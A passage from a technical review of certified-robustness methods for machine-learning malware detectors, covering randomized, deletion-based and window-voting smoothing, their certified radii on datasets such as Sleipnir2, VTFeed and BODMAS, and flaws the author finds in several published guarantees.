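Giri and colleagues' main experiment used the 2,381 EMBER features. Their malware collection contained 26,452 files, and their benign programs came from sources such as Windows and GitHub. The detector was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. To classify a file, their method works as follows:

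1. Divide the features into groups of about 50.
2. Set all the features in 20% of the groups to zero, chosen at random.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 10% of the remaining features.
4. Repeat this to make 50 copies, classify them all and return the majority label.
5. Compute a lower bound on the true vote share with the Wilson score interval, an approximate method for counts, and convert it into a radius with the formula σ × Φ⁻¹(bound).

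They interpret the result as a guarantee against every change to the feature vector with an L2 length below that radius. With 50 unanimous votes and sigma at 0.3, the formula gives a radius of about 0.3.

The formula comes from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which requires independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every coordinate. Giri and colleagues' scheme instead sets about 480 features in each copy to zero, adds noise to 190 and leaves the other 1,710 unchanged. Any single feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies. If an attacker alters that feature even slightly, the altered value appears in those copies, and the base classifier can give all of them a different label. Even a unanimous vote for the original label could therefore fall to 28%, so under this scheme the vote share alone cannot certify any radius above zero.

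The formula can give a false guarantee. Suppose a feature has the value 0, and the base classifier calls a file benign whenever that feature is above 0.05, a rule that a decision tree can easily learn. On the original file, only copies with noise on this feature can exceed the threshold, and about 96.5% of all copies get the label "malicious". With 48 of 50 votes for that label, the formula gives a radius of more than 0.2. If an attacker raises the feature to 0.1, the 72% of copies with no noise on it get the label "benign", as do some of the noisy ones, which gives "benign" about 76% of the votes. The majority label therefore changes at an L2 distance of 0.1, well inside the supposed certified radius.

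Hiding groups of features can support a different kind of certificate, based on counting the copies that an attack cannot affect. This certificate requires a changed group to be hidden in more than half of the copies, but here it is hidden in only a fifth.

For each file, Giri and colleagues also search for the largest sigma that keeps the lower bound on the vote share above one half. The theorem requires a sigma that does not depend on the input, so the image classifier of Sun and colleagues needed a second certificate for its choice of sigma. The largest sigma also does not give the largest radius, because when the bound is only just above one half, Φ⁻¹(bound) is close to zero, and so is the radius.

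### What the tests measured

Even without a valid certificate, the scheme could still make a detector more robust. Giri and colleagues tested it with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's machine code while preserving its behaviour. The undefended detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, compared with 99.77% of the malware in the ordinary test set. Most of the rewritten files had feature vectors more than 99% similar to those of the originals.

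The undefended detector performed worse only when Giri and colleagues also altered the feature vectors of the rewritten files, setting groups of features to zero and adding Gaussian noise. In a separate test with MalConv, they corrupted raw bytes. The table gives the percentage of malware each detector caught.

| Features or bytes altered | EMBER features, undefended | EMBER features, smoothed | MalConv, undefended | MalConv, smoothed |
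|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.26 | 97.11 |
| 10% | 94.77 | 99.86 | 99.66 | 97.83 |
| 20% | 91.92 | 99.78 | 99.83 | 98.61 |
| 30% | 87.92 | 99.70 | 99.96 | 99.20 |
| 40% | 84.14 | 99.60 | 100.00 | 99.56 |

In the EMBER results, a detector trained on altered feature vectors performs well on similarly altered ones. This helps against random damage, but an attacker would have to produce a working file and would choose changes that help it evade detection. Giri and colleagues conclude that code rewriting significantly degrades the undefended detector, but their result for rewriting alone contradicts this.

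The MalConv results are even less relevant to evasion. Undefended MalConv caught more malware than the smoothed version at every level of corruption. At the 40% level, its overall accuracy fell to 65.54% because it labelled almost everything as malware, including harmless programs, while the smoothed version kept an accuracy of 94.76%. Smoothing therefore prevented false alarms on corrupted files, but malware authors want the detector to label malware as harmless.

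### PDF files

Detectors for PDF malware often use extracted features too. *CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) applies randomized smoothing to PDF malware detection. According to Giri and colleagues, CertRob constrains the smoothing to suit the features and prioritizes them using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It is meant to defend against attacks on both feature vectors and actual files. Such constraints can make the noise more realistic, but a guarantee for actual files also requires a proven limit on how much each permitted edit can change the features.

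*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, avoids this conversion by stating guarantees in terms of the document's structure. A PDF organises its contents as a tree, in which a page is a branch containing text, images and other objects. One guarantee requires the detector to keep classifying a malicious PDF as malicious no matter how many pages from harmless documents an attacker inserts. According to Huang and colleagues, the method calculates limits on the classifier's output when an attacker inserts or deletes whole branches of the tree. It does not use smoothing.

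## What can be guaranteed when an attacker edits scattered bytes?

When an attacker can change bytes anywhere in a program file, smoothing can certify that a limited number of changes won't alter the detector's answer. In published tests, the limit for a typical file ranges from a few bytes to several hundred. The strongest results come from deleting random bytes, which builds on the simpler idea of hiding them.

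### Hiding random bytes

The simplest measure of scattered changes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, certified image classifiers against such changes. They hid most of each image's pixels at random, replacing them with a value that no real colour has. For handwritten digits, each copy given to the base classifier kept only 45 of the 784 pixels. The smoothed classifier still got about 97% of the digits right, and it certified more than half of them against any change to eight pixels. On ImageNet, the median certificate covered 16 pixels. A competing method that used random noise instead of hiding pixels reached medians of four on the digits and one on ImageNet.

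The certificate follows from the overlap argument. Let p now be the probability of hiding a byte, independently of the others, and let μ (mu) be the leading label's vote share. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes, and apply the same random mask to the original file and the altered one. The mask hides all r replaced bytes with probability p^r, and the two masked files are then identical. The vote share can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r. With two classes, the label keeps its majority as long as

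μ − (1 − p^r) > 1/2.

If p is 0.99 and the label has 90% of the votes, this holds for up to 50 replaced bytes. Levine and Feizi hid a fixed number of pixels, which replaces p^r with a slightly smaller number, but the difference is negligible for a large file.

In *Towards a Practical Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) applied the idea to MalConv. Hiding a fixed number of bytes would remove most or all of a small file but very little of a large one, so they hid each byte with a fixed probability, replacing it with MalConv's padding symbol. Their dataset contained about 77,000 Windows programs of up to 1 MB. The smoothed detector had a clean accuracy of 97.61%, compared with 98.03% for ordinary MalConv.

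Gibert and colleagues measured how well the detector resisted attacks but derived no certificate, and none was possible with their settings. They hid each byte with a probability of only 0.20, because that gave the best accuracy on validation files. A byte that an attacker replaces stays visible in 80% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote could fall to 20%. Certifying against a change to a single byte requires a hiding probability above 0.50. Their validation accuracy at 0.50 was 97.94%, only 0.14 percentage points below the best, so they could have hidden far more bytes with little loss of accuracy.

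Hiding bytes also does nothing about the shift that an insertion causes, because hidden bytes still take up their positions.

### Deleting bytes instead

Huang and colleagues solve this problem with deletion smoothing. Their method, RS-Del, deletes each byte independently with probability p and closes the gaps. Take the six bytes from their example program again:

85 139 236 131 236 92

One random copy might be 85 131 236. If an attacker inserts the byte 144 at the front of the file, the altered file can still produce the same copy if the deletions also remove the 144. The bytes' original positions no longer matter because the base classifier receives only the surviving bytes, in order.

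The proof compares the original and altered files using their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that both files can be reduced to by deleting bytes. Let a be the number of bytes in the original outside this subsequence, and let b be the number in the altered file.

1. A random copy of the original lacks all a of its unshared bytes with probability p^a. Such a copy is simply the shared sequence with random deletions. Let v be the label's vote share among copies of this kind.
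2. The remaining copies of the original make up a share of 1 − p^a. Even if all of them voted for the label, μ could be no more than p^a × v + 1 − p^a. So v is at least (μ − 1 + p^a)/p^a.
3. A random copy of the altered file lacks all b of its unshared bytes with probability p^b. These copies are also the shared sequence with random deletions, so the label's share among them is again v.
4. In the worst case, every other copy of the altered file votes against the label. Its share is then still at least p^b × v, which is at least

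p^(b−a) × (μ − 1 + p^a).

Suppose the six bytes belong to a larger file, and the attacker inserts the 144 and changes the 92 to 124. The original then has one unshared byte (the 92), and the altered file has two (the 144 and the 124). If p is 0.995 and the label gets 90% of the votes on the original, it gets at least 89.05% on the altered file.

Deleting bytes is enough to handle any edit because it can remove the bytes that the original and altered files don't share. Some copies of the altered file will lack a byte the attacker inserted, and some copies of the original will lack a byte the attacker deleted. For a replacement, the old byte must be deleted from the original and the new one from the altered file.

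Huang and colleagues say that Cohen and colleagues' approach, which finds the worst base classifier exactly, was not feasible here because the set of files within a given edit distance has a complicated shape. Their bound is valid but, as a result, may be looser than necessary.

### The radius for each kind of edit

If the attacker replaces s bytes, inserts i and deletes d, the label's share of the votes on the altered file is at least

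p^(i−d) × (μ − 1 + p^(s+d)).

For a given total number of edits, this is lowest when all of them are replacements. A certificate for replacements therefore covers every mixture of the three. The total is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. With two classes and a simple majority vote, setting the bound to one half gives the certified radius

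R = ⌊ log(1.5 − μ) / log p ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Hiding bytes with the same probability gives essentially the same radius, but only for replacements.

Attackers who can make only one kind of edit do less damage. If they only insert r bytes, the bound becomes p^r × μ and the radius is ⌊ log(1/(2μ)) / log p ⌋. If they only delete r bytes, the bound becomes 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r and the radius is ⌊ log(2(1 − μ)) / log p ⌋. Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn the altered file back into the original, so they list the formula for an attacker who only inserts under "deletion", and vice versa.

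The table gives the radius in bytes with p at 0.995, for vote shares known exactly.

| Vote share | Any mixture of edits | Insertions only | Deletions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 57 | 80 | 138 |
| 90% | 101 | 117 | 321 |
| 99% | 134 | 136 | 780 |

Deletions are the least harmful because every copy of the shortened file is also a possible copy of the original. If nearly all copies of the original look malicious, only a few of the shortened file's copies can look benign, unless the attacker removes very many bytes.

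### The deletion rate sets the limit

Even with a unanimous vote, the radius cannot exceed log(0.5)/log p, which is 138 bytes when p is 0.995. If an attacker replaces 139 bytes, at least one new byte survives in just over half of the copies, and in the worst case covered by the proof, all of those copies get the wrong label.

In Huang and colleagues' main test at this deletion rate, the median radius was 137 bytes, one byte below the theoretical limit because of sampling. They used 4,000 copies per certificate. Even if all 4,000 votes agree, the true share is only known to be at least 99.93% at their chosen 95% confidence level, which supports a radius of 137. At least half of the test files therefore had the largest radius the procedure could give, which requires at least 3,994 of the 4,000 votes, so a better base classifier could not raise the median.

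Their certificates each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with up to 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' work on images. A stricter confidence level would have reduced the certified radius only slightly, since 4,000 unanimous votes still give a radius of 137 bytes at 99.9% confidence.

Getting a larger radius from a majority vote requires deleting more bytes, and the deletion probability p is already very high. At p = 0.995, the base classifier receives about 5,000 bytes of a 1 MB file. The largest possible radius is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so doubling it means halving the number of bytes the classifier receives. To cover changes to 1% of a file's bytes, each copy would have to shrink to about 69 bytes on average, however large the file is.

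Huang and colleagues report radii of up to 9% of the file size at this setting, with a median of 0.0555%. A radius of 138 bytes is 9% of a file of about 1,500 bytes, and random deletion leaves around eight bytes of such a file.

### Results on two collections of programs

Huang and colleagues trained MalConv as the base classifier on files with random deletions and tested it on two collections. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public repository with harmless files from a Windows 7 machine on which they had installed over 300 software packages. VTFeed contains files submitted over two weeks to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. It labels a file malicious if at least 40 of 68 products flagged it and benign if none did, and excludes the rest. The test sets contain about 13,900 and 27,800 files, respectively, half of them malicious.

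Each detector was adjusted to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. The last column below shows the average number of bytes that remain of a 1 MB file.

| Collection | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median radius | Largest possible radius | Bytes left of 1 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | – | – | 1,000,000 |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 | 100,000 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 | 30,000 |
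| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 | 10,000 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 | 5,000 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 | 1,000 |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | – | – | 1,000,000 |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 | 30,000 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 | 10,000 |

On Sleipnir2, deleting 99.5% of every file lowers clean accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. At that deletion rate, the detector correctly classified and certified 91% of the test files at a radius of 128 bytes. More than 10^606 different files lie within that distance of a 10 KB program, too many to check one by one. The certificate takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier.

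The accuracy holds up surprisingly well. MalConv processes 500 bytes at a time, and after this much deletion those 500 bytes come from a stretch of about 100,000 in the original file, so few instructions or readable strings can survive intact. Huang and colleagues suggest that the detector may rely on properties that withstand deletion, such as file size and the frequency of each byte value, or on clues that occur many times in a file. They also suggest that the files in these collections may simply be easy to classify.

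The VTFeed results are much less favourable. Accuracy drops by 6.8 points at a deletion rate of 97% and by 12 points at 99%. The chosen false alarm rate is low, so nearly all of the loss is missed malware. At 99% deletion, the detector misses roughly a quarter of the malicious files, whereas ordinary MalConv misses about 2%. In return, the user gets a guarantee that covers edits to at most 68 bytes.

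VTFeed's terms of use kept Huang and colleagues from running it on their computing cluster, so they tested only these two rates, and VTFeed has no result comparable to the 91% at 128 bytes. The gap between the datasets may exist partly because Sleipnir2's harmless and malicious files come from entirely different sources, which may give a detector easy clues, while VTFeed's come from a single stream.

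Huang and colleagues also trained a version that hides bytes instead of deleting them, and compared the two on Sleipnir2 against attacks that only replace bytes. At equal rates of hiding and deletion, deletion gave higher certified accuracy at every radius. The certificates are nearly identical, so the advantage must come mostly from the base classifier's votes. The hiding version learned more slowly and ended up fitting its training data less well.

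### Larger radii for malicious files

A majority vote treats both labels alike, but malware authors only want malicious files to pass as benign. Huang and colleagues therefore let the detector call a file malicious whenever the share of malicious votes exceeds a threshold η (eta), which can be well below one half. An attacker then has to push the share all the way down to η, and the radius for a malicious file becomes

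⌊ log(1 + η − μ) / log p ⌋.

Left alone, a low threshold would flag many harmless programs. Huang and colleagues compensated by making the base classifier stricter about which copies it calls malicious, until the false alarm rate was back at 0.5%. These are the results on Sleipnir2 with 99.5% deletion:

| Share of malicious votes needed | Malware missed | Median radius, malicious files | Largest possible | Median radius, harmless files |
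|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 | 138 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 | 459 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 | 597 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 | 918 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 | 1,057 | 0 |

The median radius for malicious files rises to 582 bytes, more than four times the original, while the detector misses almost the same amount of malware. The median for harmless files falls to a single byte, which is practically no guarantee against someone who wants a harmless program flagged. A threshold of 5% looks better because it gives nearly the same radius for malware and keeps a radius of ten bytes for harmless files.

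At thresholds below 5%, the vote share limits the radius more than the deletion rate does. At a threshold of 1%, a unanimous vote would give a radius of 918 bytes, but the median is 582. That corresponds to a vote share of only about 95.6%, because the stricter base classifier misses more copies of a typical malicious file.

### What a hundred bytes can cover

To judge whether such radii matter, Huang and colleagues used YARA, a popular tool that checks files against detection rules. They ran a commercial security firm's rules on a sample of VTFeed files and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore avoid most of these matches by editing fewer than 128 bytes, and some of the certificates cover that many edits.

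The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it concerns a different kind of detector. A rule may depend on one short pattern, whereas a neural network can use evidence from the whole file, so attacks on a network often change many more bytes. Huang and colleagues examined five published attacks. Two alter unused or unimportant header fields and change medians of 17 and 58 bytes. The medians for the other three range from about 17 KB to 2.1 MB, far larger than any radius in the tables.

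Counting instructions instead of bytes lets a certificate cover somewhat larger changes. For this version, Huang and colleagues used a disassembler, which recovers machine instructions from a file's bytes, and deleted whole instructions. Bytes outside the instructions still counted one by one. The six example bytes form three instructions, so rewriting all of them counts as three edits instead of six. On Sleipnir2 with 99.5% deletion, clean accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 units. Both figures are almost the same as for bytes, but each unit can now contain several bytes.

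This radius is harder to translate into an attacker's edits to the file. Instructions on Windows PCs vary in length, so one changed byte can make the disassembler divide the following bytes differently. A single edit to the file may then count as several edits to the list of instructions.

### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate suits some files better than others. At 99.5%, a file of 2 MB keeps about 10,000 bytes and one of 20 KB keeps about 100, yet both have the same maximum radius. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the length of the input. Their basic rule sets it to

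1 − k/length,

with a lower limit for short inputs. Above that limit, every input keeps about k elements on average, however long it is.

The fixed-rate proof doesn't cover this, because an attacker who inserts or deletes elements also changes the deletion rate. Copies made from the shared sequence then no longer have the same distribution for both inputs. How much more or less likely a copy becomes depends on how many elements it retains. The new proof assumes the worst base classifier consistent with the measured vote share. This classifier gives the right label mainly to copies that the edit makes rarer. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different weights and values to reach a target value with the least total weight. The certification program solves this problem for every combination of r insertions, deletions and replacements, increasing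 r by one until some combination could change the answer. If the rate is constant, the result matches the earlier bound almost exactly.

Huang and colleagues tested the method only on four text datasets, not on malware. The texts averaged 134 to 270 words, and the edits were to whole words. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups inputs by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group.

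| Dataset | Fixed 90%, accuracy | Fixed 90%, mean radius | AdaptDel, accuracy | AdaptDel, mean radius | AdaptDel+, accuracy | AdaptDel+, mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 58.6% | 0.75 | 57.0% | 0.99 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.0% | 2.86 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 97.8% | 5.03 | 97.7% | 6.25 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| LUN news articles | 98.2% | 4.94 | 97.9% | 5.65 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

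The basic rule increases the mean radius by 14% to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles it on emails and news articles, but part of that gain probably comes from deleting more words overall. When Huang and colleagues raised the basic rule's lower limit from 90% to 95%, its mean radius on emails rose to 11.58 words with 97.7% accuracy, which is close to what AdaptDel+ achieved. They did not report results at a fixed rate of 95% for comparison.

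Program files vary far more in length than these texts, so the idea could matter more for malware. If a detector kept about 5,000 bytes of every file, the largest possible radius for replaced bytes would be 13 in a 100 KB file, 138 in a 1 MB file and 276 in a 2 MB file. Small files would lose most of their guarantee, but the base classifier would receive much more of each one as input. Only a test on real programs could show whether that would recover the accuracy lost on VTFeed.

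## What can be guaranteed when an attacker inserts or overwrites blocks of bytes?

Many published attacks change thousands of bytes, far more than deletion smoothing can certify, but the changed bytes lie in one or a few contiguous blocks. If a detector cuts the file into windows, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote, a single block can change only some of the votes. Certificates based on this method cover overwritten blocks of up to hundreds of kilobytes. Inserted blocks are harder to cover because they shift all the bytes after them. If longer files also get more votes, an attacker can overturn even a unanimous vote by roughly doubling the file's length.

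### Counting the windows a block can reach

The method is de-randomized smoothing, as used against stickers on images, except that the windows lie end to end and don't overlap. A block of p bytes touches at most

⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows of length w, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra window is there because a block can lie across a boundary. Even 100 bytes can fall partly in one window and partly in the next. As on images, each touched window can shrink the lead by two votes.

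Saha, Wang and colleagues applied this to program files in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* (2023), which they expanded and presented at ICLR 2024 as *DRSM* (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv). They cut programs off at 2 MB, pad shorter ones with zeros to that length, and split the result into 4 to 24 windows. Their code trains a separate copy of MalConv for each window position, so one network always receives the headers and another the end of the file.

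With eight windows of 256 KB each, an overwritten block of up to 256 KB touches at most two windows. Suppose six windows vote "malicious" and two vote "benign". The worst block flips two malicious votes and leaves a tie at four each. DRSM counts ties as malicious, so the file is still detected, and six malicious votes are enough for a certificate. A file with five malicious votes could drop to three, so it gets no certificate. A harmless file needs seven benign votes for a certificate, because a tie would count as malicious.

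A block of up to 512 KB can touch three windows, so a malicious file needs seven of the eight votes to be certified. A block of up to 768 KB can touch four, so the file needs all eight. No harmless file can be certified against a block that large, because switching four votes always produces at least a tie.

### More windows or better accuracy

Saha and colleagues trained and tested on VTFeed and on PACE, a new collection of about 15,500 harmless programs from free download sites. They took further malware from VirusShare, a public repository. They collected new harmless programs partly because such software also changes over time. A version of MalConv trained on older collections scored 98.91% on VTFeed but wrongly flagged 12.22% of the PACE files as malware.

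The table gives percentages on their test set. The fourth column is for a block as long as one window, as in their main results. That length varies by row, so the last column uses their detailed results to compare all the detectors for a 256 KB block.

| Windows | Window length | Clean accuracy | Certified, block of one window | Certified, block of 256 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18 | 12.20 | 12.20 |
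| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79 | 40.85 | 40.85 |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88 | 46.21 | 32.90 |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30 | 49.17 | 31.79 |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15 | 52.68 | 38.82 |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24 | 53.97 | 45.10 |

Ordinary MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.61%. Going from 4 windows to 24 lowers clean accuracy by eight points and steadily raises the certified accuracy in the fourth column, but much of that gain comes from certifying smaller blocks. At 256 KB, the detector with 24 windows has a certified accuracy only four points higher than the one with 8, and detectors with 12, 16 or 20 windows do worse than the one with 8.

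The result for four windows is low partly because of the voting rule. An attacker who touches two of the four windows can always produce a tie, so the 12.2% consists entirely of malicious files with unanimous votes.

For the eight-window detector, certified accuracy is 18.85% for blocks of up to 512 KB and 3.7% for blocks of up to 768 KB. Saha and colleagues also state that their detectors certify 37% to 64% of files against changes of 200 KB, but none of their detailed test results exceeds 54%.

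No detector can correctly classify both malicious and harmless programs shorter than 256 KB and also certify them against an attacker who overwrites a 256 KB block. After padding, two such programs, one malicious and one harmless, differ only in the first 256 KB, so overwriting that block turns one into the other. A detector that certified the malicious program would therefore have to label the harmless one malicious too, along with every other program that short.

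Lee (2025), in *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers*, modified DRSM to make better use of its base classifiers on small files, which improved both clean and certified accuracy. Lee also adapted PatchCleanser, the masking defence for images, for malware, and this version certified some files against changes too large for the modified DRSM to certify.

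### Why an inserted block escapes the rule

The counting rule assumes that the windows outside the block stay the same, which is true for overwriting but not for inserting. If an attacker inserts 4,096 bytes just after the headers, everything after them shifts 4,096 bytes toward the end of the file. Each later window then starts with the last 4,096 bytes of the window before it and loses its own last 4,096. An insertion near the start can therefore change all eight windows, and the rule can then no longer guarantee anything.

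The base classifiers may well give the same answers for the shifted windows, since most of their contents are unchanged, but the proof can't depend on this because it must hold for every possible base classifier. Saha and colleagues describe their threat model as adding or modifying bytes in one contiguous portion of the file, but the proof covers added bytes only if they don't shift the rest of the file.

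Appending satisfies that condition. In a file shorter than 2 MB, bytes added at the end replace the zeros that DRSM would have added, so the detector receives the same input as if the attacker had overwritten a block. The number of windows stays at eight, so the appended bytes cannot add votes.

### Aligning sections with chunks

In *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) developed a similar defence with fixed-length chunks, so the number of votes depends on the length of the file. They certified it against overwriting and appending. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) extended it to insertions elsewhere in the file.

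Their repair uses the structure of Windows programs. Before cutting the file into chunks, the detector reads the headers to find where each section begins and ends. It then adds zeros after the headers and after each section until each part fills a whole number of chunks. The zeros are added only to the classifier's copy, so they don't affect the program.

Suppose the chunks are 4,096 bytes long, the headers take up 1,024 bytes, and an attacker inserts 512 bytes between the headers and the first section. Without padding, the first section starts 512 bytes later, and every chunk in the file changes. With padding, zeros fill the rest of the headers' chunk, and the first section starts at the beginning of the next one. The inserted bytes replace some of those zeros, so the sections don't move and only the headers' chunk changes.

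Padding makes less difference with short chunks. The Windows format requires sections to start at multiples of the file alignment, a number given in each file's headers. In the sample used for *EXE-Bench*, a comparison of 30 malware detectors, the largest file alignment was 4,096 bytes (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026). An insertion of 4,096 bytes moves the later sections by eight chunks of 512 bytes, so the chunks in those sections keep their contents even without padding.

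The guarantee covers bytes inserted between sections, at the end of a section, in a new section or at the end of the file, but not bytes inserted in the middle of a section, which push the rest of that section across the chunk boundaries.

The guarantee also depends on the section table, which the attacker controls. If an edit changes where the table places a section's start, the detector may divide the same bytes differently, and many votes can change at once. The theorem doesn't count these changes because it treats the section boundaries as fixed.

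### Certified accuracy by share of the file

Gibert and colleagues trained one base classifier on chunks taken from random places in the training files. At test time, the classifier labels every chunk of a program, and a tie between malicious and benign labels counts as malicious. They used BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, training on the older files and testing on the newest ones.

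They measured blocks as a percentage of each file's length, which avoids DRSM's difficulty with short programs. The table gives certified accuracy in percent with MalConv as the base classifier. Clean accuracy was 96.06% with 512-byte chunks, 96.23% with 4,096-byte chunks and 96.96% for undefended MalConv.

| Block length, share of file | Overwritten, 512-byte chunks | Overwritten, 4,096-byte chunks | Inserted, 512-byte chunks | Inserted, 4,096-byte chunks |
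|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36 | 91.96 | 95.83 | 94.30 |
| 10% | 93.49 | 89.77 | 94.94 | 93.50 |
| 20% | 88.21 | 83.52 | 93.68 | 92.18 |
| 30% | 80.46 | 71.59 | 91.57 | 89.54 |
| 40% | 62.49 | 49.06 | 88.49 | 87.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 85.57 | 83.62 |
| 70% | – | – | 76.80 | 72.44 |
| 90% | – | – | 43.06 | 32.04 |
| 100% | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The zeros result from the voting rule and would occur with any base classifier. A block that overwrites half the file can touch more than half the chunks, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the result. An inserted block leaves most of the old votes in place and adds new ones, so it must be about as long as the whole file to overturn a unanimous vote.

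These are by far the largest certified changes reported for program files. Surprisingly, 512 bytes at a time are enough for a clean accuracy of 96%. Saha and colleagues attribute DRSM's loss of accuracy to short windows being less likely to contain enough signs of malware, but their shortest windows are more than 150 times as long as these chunks. The two detectors used different data and training, so we can't tell from these results whether their explanation is right.

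Other features of the test make the results less certain:

- Gibert and colleagues left out all files larger than 1 MB to save computation. This removed about 43% of the BODMAS collection, including nearly half of the harmless programs.
- Results could differ greatly between periods. With a different base network, AvastConv, and 512-byte chunks, clean accuracy was 96.24% on the test files but only 86.89% on the validation files. Undefended AvastConv scored over 98% on both.
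- The percentages combine harmless and malicious files and don't come from a fixed false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues held theirs at 0.5% when they tested deletion smoothing, so the clean accuracies of the two methods aren't directly comparable.

Ponte and colleagues trained detectors with both kinds of window voting on the same 600,000 programs. They report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. MalConv scored 0.99 on its own and 0.94 with either kind of voting. They set the thresholds of detectors without voting to give a false alarm rate of 1%, but kept a simple majority for the voting detectors to avoid interfering with the certificates. They did not compute certified accuracy.

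### A missing vote in the insertion theorem

For overwriting, Gibert and colleagues require a lead of twice the number of chunks that the block can touch. For insertions, they require a lead of only

⌈p/z⌉ + 1,

where z is the chunk length. New chunks add votes for the wrong label without taking any away from the right one, so each costs the lead one vote instead of two. But the theorem applies this lower cost to every affected chunk, including one that may have existed before the attack.

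Suppose a 2,000-byte file is split into four chunks of up to 512 bytes, all labelled malicious. The last chunk has room for 48 more bytes. An attacker appends 1,536 bytes. The theorem requires a lead of four votes for an attack of this size, so it certifies the file. But the first 48 new bytes go into the last chunk and can switch its vote, and the other 1,488 make three new chunks, which can all vote "benign". The vote would then be four to three for "benign", so the certificate is wrong.

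Switching the existing vote moves the lead by two, and the new chunks can move it by a further ⌈p/z⌉. The required lead should therefore be

⌈p/z⌉ + 2.

The padding step avoids this error if the added bytes start a new chunk, but not if they extend a section whose last chunk is partly empty, because they then replace the zeros in that chunk.

Insertions usually require changes to the headers too. A new section needs an entry in the section table, and a longer section needs its size updated there. The vote from each changed header chunk can also switch, which reduces the lead by two votes. With 512-byte chunks and 1,024 bytes of headers, the required lead could rise by as many as four votes.

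The published certified accuracies for insertions are therefore somewhat too high, but probably not by much. The condition for overwriting a block is at least as strict as the corrected condition for inserting one of the same length. For blocks longer than 1,536 bytes, the overwriting condition also covers two changed header chunks. Ignoring header changes in very small files, the correct certified accuracy for a 10% insertion with 512-byte chunks is between 93.49% and 94.94%. The error matters most for files with few chunks, where a single vote makes up much of the lead.

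### Several blocks and small files

These certificates depend much more on how many places an attacker changes than on how many bytes. They have to cover every chunk that the attacker's blocks can touch, so each additional block adds at least one chunk unless it falls entirely within chunks that have already changed. With 512-byte chunks, a single block of 50,000 bytes touches at most 99 chunks, the same number as 99 single bytes in different chunks.

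With DRSM's long windows, six malicious votes out of eight certify a file against any single overwritten block of 256 KB, but against only two overwritten bytes in arbitrary places. Changing a third byte in a third window could change the result to "benign". Even a unanimous vote can't certify a file against five overwritten bytes in arbitrary places. Attacks that rewrite instructions throughout a program change bytes in many windows, so Saha and colleagues exclude them from their threat model.

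Short chunks protect much better against scattered changes. If Gibert and colleagues' detector certifies a 1 MB file against an overwritten block of 10%, the winning class leads by at least 412 votes, which is enough to cover any 206 overwritten bytes as well. Deletion smoothing with a majority vote and a deletion rate of 99.5% can certify at most 138 bytes. But it also covers bytes inserted or deleted anywhere, and its limit doesn't depend on file length, whereas the chunk certificate for a 10% block would cover only 21 scattered bytes in a 100 KB file.

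Small files produce too few votes for a large lead. Gibert and colleagues give the example of a malicious file of 10,000 bytes, which yields only three chunks of 4,096 bytes. A small block that crosses a chunk boundary affects two of them and can decide the vote. This helps explain why longer chunks do worse even when the block is only 1% of the file. Certified accuracy for overwriting is 4.3 points below clean accuracy with 4,096-byte chunks and 0.7 points below with 512-byte chunks.

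### When adding bytes is nearly free

An attacker who overwrites bytes would struggle to change more than 10% of a file, because the program must still run afterwards. Saha and colleagues argue that altering even 200 KB of a 2 MB malicious file would be very difficult.

An attacker who adds bytes can easily exceed the same limit. Extra sections and bytes after the last section needn't affect how the program runs, and they only increase its storage and download time. Few people would notice 200 KB added to a 200 KB program, yet this exceeds every insertion certificate that Gibert and colleagues' detector can issue. A patch covering half an image, by contrast, would be conspicuous. DRSM could still certify the 200 KB program with six malicious votes, because its number of windows is fixed and the added bytes would change only the first two.

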